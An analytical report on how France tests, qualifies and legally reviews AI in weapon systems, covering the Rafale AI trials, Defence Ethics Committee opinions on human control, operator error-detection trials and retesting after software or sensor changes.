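In September 2026, Dassault Aviation (2026) announced that it had flight-tested two AI algorithms on the Rafale. According to *Dassault Aviation a testé deux IA souveraines à bord du Rafale* (Guillot, 2026), Dassault developed one itself and the other with Thales and Thales's AI unit, cortAIx. Dassault said the algorithms were part of an effort to bring supervised AI into the cockpit to help the crew, but did not disclose what either one does. *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (Satam, 2026) notes that the company did not describe the test configuration either. Dassault's earlier work with cortAIx ranged from observation to decision-making and planning, so the algorithms' functions could be anything from fairly harmless to highly critical.

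It is unclear whether the DGA took part. Guillot does not mention the agency, and Satam refers to it as having just awarded the first technology contracts for the F5, the Rafale's next major version.

Dassault considers the algorithms mature enough to be eligible for future Rafale upgrades, but this is the supplier's own judgement and falls well short of qualification. A flight can show that the software runs on the aircraft and copes with real sensor data. To qualify the software, the DGA would need a specification for each function, a fixed version of the software and results from the full range of conditions in which crews will use it. While the functions remain secret, outsiders cannot tell what would count as a failure.

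The DGA has qualified earlier versions of the Rafale as complete packages. In March 2023, it qualified the F4.1 standard, which included an improved infrared sensor, a helmet-mounted sight and larger cockpit displays, according to Army Recognition. The later F4.3 standard includes a Thales targeting pod with AI algorithms. DefenseMirror's *France Conducts Rafale F4.3 Trials to Shape Final Standard Definition* reports that the DGA took part in trials of that standard with air force and navy test units. The DGA described the results as a foundation for further development, so its participation in a trial does not amount to qualification.

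The Rafale F5 is due to include AI functions that reduce the crew's workload, and the DGA now has its own aircraft to test it. On 2 November 2026, the DGA delivered a new Rafale fitted with many sensors to its flight-test centre (Lausson, 2026, *Rafale F5*). The aircraft, B374, will serve as a test aircraft for the F5 and will never fly combat missions. It should reach its final form in 2028.

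## Human control, legal review and new checks after a change

AI that reduces a crew's workload, such as the functions planned for the Rafale F5, also takes over some of the checking the crew used to do. France has therefore limited what a machine may decide. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, named three principles for defence AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control and permanent command responsibility. She added that France refuses to entrust life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond any human control.

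### What human control requires

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) defines this position more precisely. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) can change its own operating rules and so exceed the limits people set for it. A partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) can identify, classify, intercept and engage targets, but only within limits of time and space and under conditions that a commander has set. The commander must keep assessing the situation and reporting on it. The committee accepts PALWS on conditions, but says that France should not use, make or export LAWS, because they would break the chain of command and offer no assurance of respecting the law of armed conflict.

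The ministry promised to study the opinion and, as ActuIA reported, condemned fully autonomous weapons in almost the same terms. The forces probably lose little by renouncing these weapons, since an Assemblée nationale report had already found in 2020 that they saw no operational value in them.

The refusal also does not cover every weapon that can fire without human intervention. One of the committee's examples is Phalanx, a gun that defends US warships. Once in service, it detects, classifies and fires at threats by itself. But it works within a fixed framework and cannot rewrite its rules, so it would not meet the committee's definition of a LAWS. The committee also notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts as autonomous some systems that French doctrine calls semi-autonomous. In French usage, human control can therefore mean that a commander sets the limits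 in advance, without anyone approving each shot.

For each mission, the committee wants the command to define the target, the limits in space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission under way, or cancel it. The committee also insists that the line between LAWS and PALWS should depend on safeguards, including technical qualification, as well as on soldiers using the weapon properly. If the DGA followed this advice, its trials would have to cover these limits as well as the weapon's performance. For instance, testers might try to make the weapon leave its assigned area, or check how late an operator can still abort an attack.

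*Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, a 2025 opinion from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, says that training should enable soldiers to recognise when an AI function is degraded, compromised or insufficient. They then need to take back control ("reprendre la main"). Operators and commanders keep the right to decide differently from the machine. The committee considers doubts based on intuition legitimate and expects commanders who have them to check whenever possible.

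### Measuring how many errors operators catch

Someone has to measure how often soldiers recognise a degraded function before the DGA can treat this advice as a requirement. Suppose software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are errors, and an operator has to approve each one. An operator who catches 60% of the errors leaves 8, while an overloaded operator who catches 20% leaves 16. The DGA can therefore conclude very little about safety from the fact that a human validates every alert.

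More generally, if the software makes *e* errors per 1,000 alerts and the operator catches a share *c* of them, *e*(1 − *c*) errors get through. If the forces can accept 8 uncaught errors per 1,000 alerts, the software may make 20 when the operator catches 60%, but only 10 when the operator catches 20%. A project team that relies on human validation to make a function less critical therefore has to know *c* for tired and busy operators, not only for rested ones.

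The committee gives several reasons to expect *c* to fall. In 2021 it warned that automation interferes with the ways soldiers normally detect errors and can make their attention wander. It also warned that soldiers may come to trust the machine blindly or lose confidence in their ability to take over. In its 2025 opinion, the committee added fatigue, stress and skill as factors, and called for ergonomic studies under real operating conditions, including degraded ones.

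A project team could build a trial from these factors. Griffon crews might check recorded alerts when rested, then check an equally difficult set after a night without sleep, with constant radio traffic, little time per alert and one camera not working. Testers would plant errors without telling the crews where, and record how many the crews caught and how long they took to regain control. Testers would also have to count the correct alerts that the crews rejected. If 20 of 1,000 alerts were wrong, a crew that rejected everything would catch all 20 errors but lose 980 correct alerts.

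Such trials have to be large. If an operator catches 12 errors out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Measuring it to within ten points takes about 92 errors, or 4,600 alerts at an error rate of 2%. Testers can shorten the trial by planting more errors, but people tend to search less carefully for things they rarely find, so crews who met an error every few minutes would probably be more vigilant in the trial than in the field.

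The operator also needs other information to check the alert against. A gunner who has only the blurred image the software analysed can do little more than accept the alert or guess.

### Automation under saturation attack

Under the 2025 Ministère des Armées opinion, only people may evaluate risks and decide whether to accept them. The opinion also accepts that the forces must be able to automate certain tasks during saturation attacks, when the enemy uses automated systems, and in high-intensity combat more broadly. The committee wants AI tools robust enough to propose reliable "instinctive solutions" when a decision-maker is overloaded, though someone in that state is also badly placed to judge whether a proposal is sound.

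The committee's main reason is speed. Its 2021 opinion cites missiles that fly faster than Mach 5, swarms of small armed drones, and computer attacks that happen almost instantly. A missile flying at Mach 5 covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so one that a ship detects 30 kilometres away arrives in about 18 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator who has to approve each interception has less than two seconds per missile. CREC's *Armes autonomes et combats a haute intensite* (2022), from a French army research centre, argues that controlling a fight against such a fast attack far exceeds human cognitive and perceptual abilities.

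The committee's two positions are compatible if the commander accepts the risk beforehand. A ship's captain might allow automatic fire for the next 20 minutes at anything that approaches faster than Mach 3. The captain has weighed the general risk, but not the risk of firing at each object. This form of control is reasonable over open sea, where nothing civilian flies that fast. It is much weaker on a road where soldiers and fleeing families use the same kind of car.

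A committee member defended the 2021 opinion in War on the Rocks, and soon afterwards Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a German group critical of militarisation, objected to it. The group's *Frankreich* (2021) argues that the tempo and the volume of material prevent the human from making a qualified final decision. The ICRC has a deeper objection to autonomous weapons, which is that processes driven by sensors, software and machines in effect replace human decisions about life and death.

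Informationsstelle Militarisierung offers no evidence for its claim, but the committee's own warning about blind trust supports it, and operator trials could show whether it holds for a given system. If operators under saturation catch almost no errors, their approval is a formality, and the software should meet the standard for an unsupervised function. The 2021 opinion mentions a suitable method, which is to assess a function's impact and supervision together and qualify most extensively the functions with strong impact and little supervision. This would make the weapon safer, but the ICRC's objection would remain because a person still would not be making the decision.

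### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires France, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, so a manufacturer's assurance cannot replace the review. Because it also covers acquisition, a weapon bought off the shelf needs a legal review even when Instruction 1618 exempts it from full qualification.

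France carries out the legal review as needed during the preparation, production and use of a weapon system. Under the rule quoted by the Defence Ethics Committee, a system already in service needs a new review when obsolescence or an innovation changes its functions "in a manner that could challenge the previous legality opinion". Letting a lookout detector propose targets would meet this test, unlike replacing a worn-out camera with an identical one. A retrained model is harder to classify, because its function keeps the same name but it may mark different people.

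The committee recommends going further than the rule requires. In 2021 it stressed the importance of a complete review whenever engineers develop decision-making autonomy in a lethal weapon. In 2025 it extended this to any AI technology in a system used by the forces, particularly for identification, classification or opening fire. Taken literally, that includes the tool for identifying spare parts, which seems excessive. The committee reasons that AI is not a weapon in itself, so lawyers have to examine how the forces use it.

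An appendix to the 2021 opinion lists questions that lawyers should ask in the review, about what criteria the system uses to recognise targets, what it does when uncertain, how late commanders can cancel an action, and whether the system keeps learning during missions. Lawyers can hardly answer these questions without the engineers' test results.

Lawful, reliable and qualified mean different things. A gun that accurately hits every person in view may be reliable and meet its specification, but using it in a crowded market would be unlawful because it does not distinguish fighters from civilians. A lookout aid that misses half the people in view may be lawful but too unreliable to be much use. A detector that the DGA has qualified for European forests may be unreliable in a desert, which its specification did not cover.

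### What to test again after a change

Instruction 1618 requires the project team to track changes to a qualified system, and the committee's Principle 7 recommends new checks when systems or their uses change. The English version says these checks "must be reviewed", while the French requires only that people consider revising them ("doit être envisagée"), at a frequency that suits the stakes.

Neither text lists the tests to repeat after a given change to a learned system. The way such systems work suggests roughly this division:

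| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Trials of the camera, computer and display | Detection in every condition, and some operator trials |
| New sensor | Checks of the ordinary software and the display | Detection with the new sensor, and behaviour when it fails |
| Extended use | Results for the old task and conditions | Risk analysis, detection in the new conditions, operator trials and often the legal review |

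Retraining can change all of a model's parameters at once, so a model that is better on average may fail where its predecessor succeeded. Suppose 1,000 test images each show one person, and the old model misses 50 of them while the new one misses 40. The new model might find 35 of the 50 people the old one missed, but miss 25 that the old one found. If most of those 25 are lying down, the new model would be worse for a crew worried about ambushes. Engineers would see this only by comparing the two models' results image by image.

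Operators' behaviour changes too. If retraining the software cuts its errors from 20 to 10 per 1,000 alerts, but crews come to trust it and catch 20% of errors instead of 60%, 8 errors get through, the same as before.

The Defence Ethics Committee recommended in 2021 that machine learning take place off-line, so that people keep control over the data and the changes. A weapon that learned during a mission would soon differ from the configuration that the DGA qualified. The committee does not rule out such learning, but wants clear conditions for it.

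A new sensor can cause errors even if the software doesn't change, because a camera with different contrast gives the model images unlike those it learned from. Engineers could mount the old and new cameras side by side and compare the model's results on the same scenes, which would be cheaper than repeating every trial.

The committee accepts that commanders may modify a mission when they extend a PALWS's use, but it wants a regulated technical and operational process for any change to the system's "field of employment". Sending a weapon to the next valley is a new mission, and using it against a new kind of target is probably a new field of employment. Moving it from a European forest to the Sahel could be either. The distinction matters because a military authority can already depart from the DGA's safety opinion on its own responsibility.

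Recordings from the field can make retesting much cheaper, since engineers can replay them through a new version before anyone installs it. The committee wants operators to report errors and someone to record the type and context of each one. In 2021 it also asked for this feedback to reach the technical and legal authorities. However, crews will report false detections far more than misses, because they see a false rectangle at once but may never learn about a person the software missed. If the vehicle saves images only when a rectangle appears, the recordings will also lack most misses. Saving random samples for people to label later would largely solve this, provided engineers did not use the same images for both retraining and testing.

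The committee also considers it crucial to be able to retrain systems on real data "annotated according to their compliance with our values". It does not explain how this would work. Perhaps annotators would label a surrendering soldier as someone the system must not propose as a target. That label is a legal judgement, so whoever writes the labelling instructions would need a lawyer's help.

### Pressure to move faster

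The DGA is adding AI to systems that the forces already use. On 10 December 2025, Airbus (2025) announced a DGA framework contract worth up to €50 million to integrate AI components into weapon, information, communication and cybersecurity systems. The work starts with Spationav, France's maritime surveillance system, where AI will combine satellite data with the system's own data. Spationav has sensors and cameras at 105 sites along the coast, according to Janes.

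An error in merging data is hard for an operator to catch. If the software mistakes two ships for one, the operator sees a single ship and has no alert to reject. Trials should therefore include ships sailing close together, and compare the new picture with the one Spationav gave before. Kozlowskyj (2025), in *Airbus's AI Contract with the French Military*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and of faster escalation if AI assessments are wrong or manipulated by an adversary.

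Airbus mentions AMIAD's involvement but does not discuss testing, qualification or requalification. Its press files call the contract Malicia. The DGA (2022) used the same name for an earlier framework contract covering Thales components, and said it stood for the "agile" maturation of software for integrating AI. Agile development usually means frequent small releases, so decisions about what to retest could be frequent under these contracts.

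Patrick Pailloux, the head of the DGA, is behind the agency's review of its contract clauses, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). The review favours open architectures, which could make retesting easier because engineers can test a module separately if its connections to the rest of the system are well defined. Open architectures also create more combinations to test. A vehicle with a camera, a detector and a tracking program, each available in four versions, has 64 possible configurations, and a detector that works with one camera may fail with another. The DGA does not appear to have published the revised clauses, so it is unclear whether they specify who must repeat the tests after a module is replaced, and who pays.

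In June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, designated defence AI an essential security interest, a status that allows exceptional purchasing procedures under EU law. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) says she aims to cut some delays from months to weeks, and puts AMIAD in charge of carrying out the decision. The statement calls the new status a "qualification", a legal label unrelated to the DGA's technical finding. It does not mention testing after a change.

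The statement defines defence AI as AI in systems that allow the use or suppression of force, so the faster procedures are meant for many of the functions that need the most evidence. Buying software sooner does not shorten the testing. For example, 500 hours of range trials still take about three months at 40 hours a week. If the contract takes only a few weeks, the trials become the longest remaining step and an obvious place to try to save time.

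A French civilian rule on software changes could serve as a comparison. *Doctrine IA n°2*, which the state's digital directorate (DINUM) issued on 3 December 2026, covers the use of AI to write government software. A person must approve every change on the basis of evidence proportionate to the risk, and developers must be able to trace and reverse AI-assisted work. The doctrine excludes classified systems and operational command systems.
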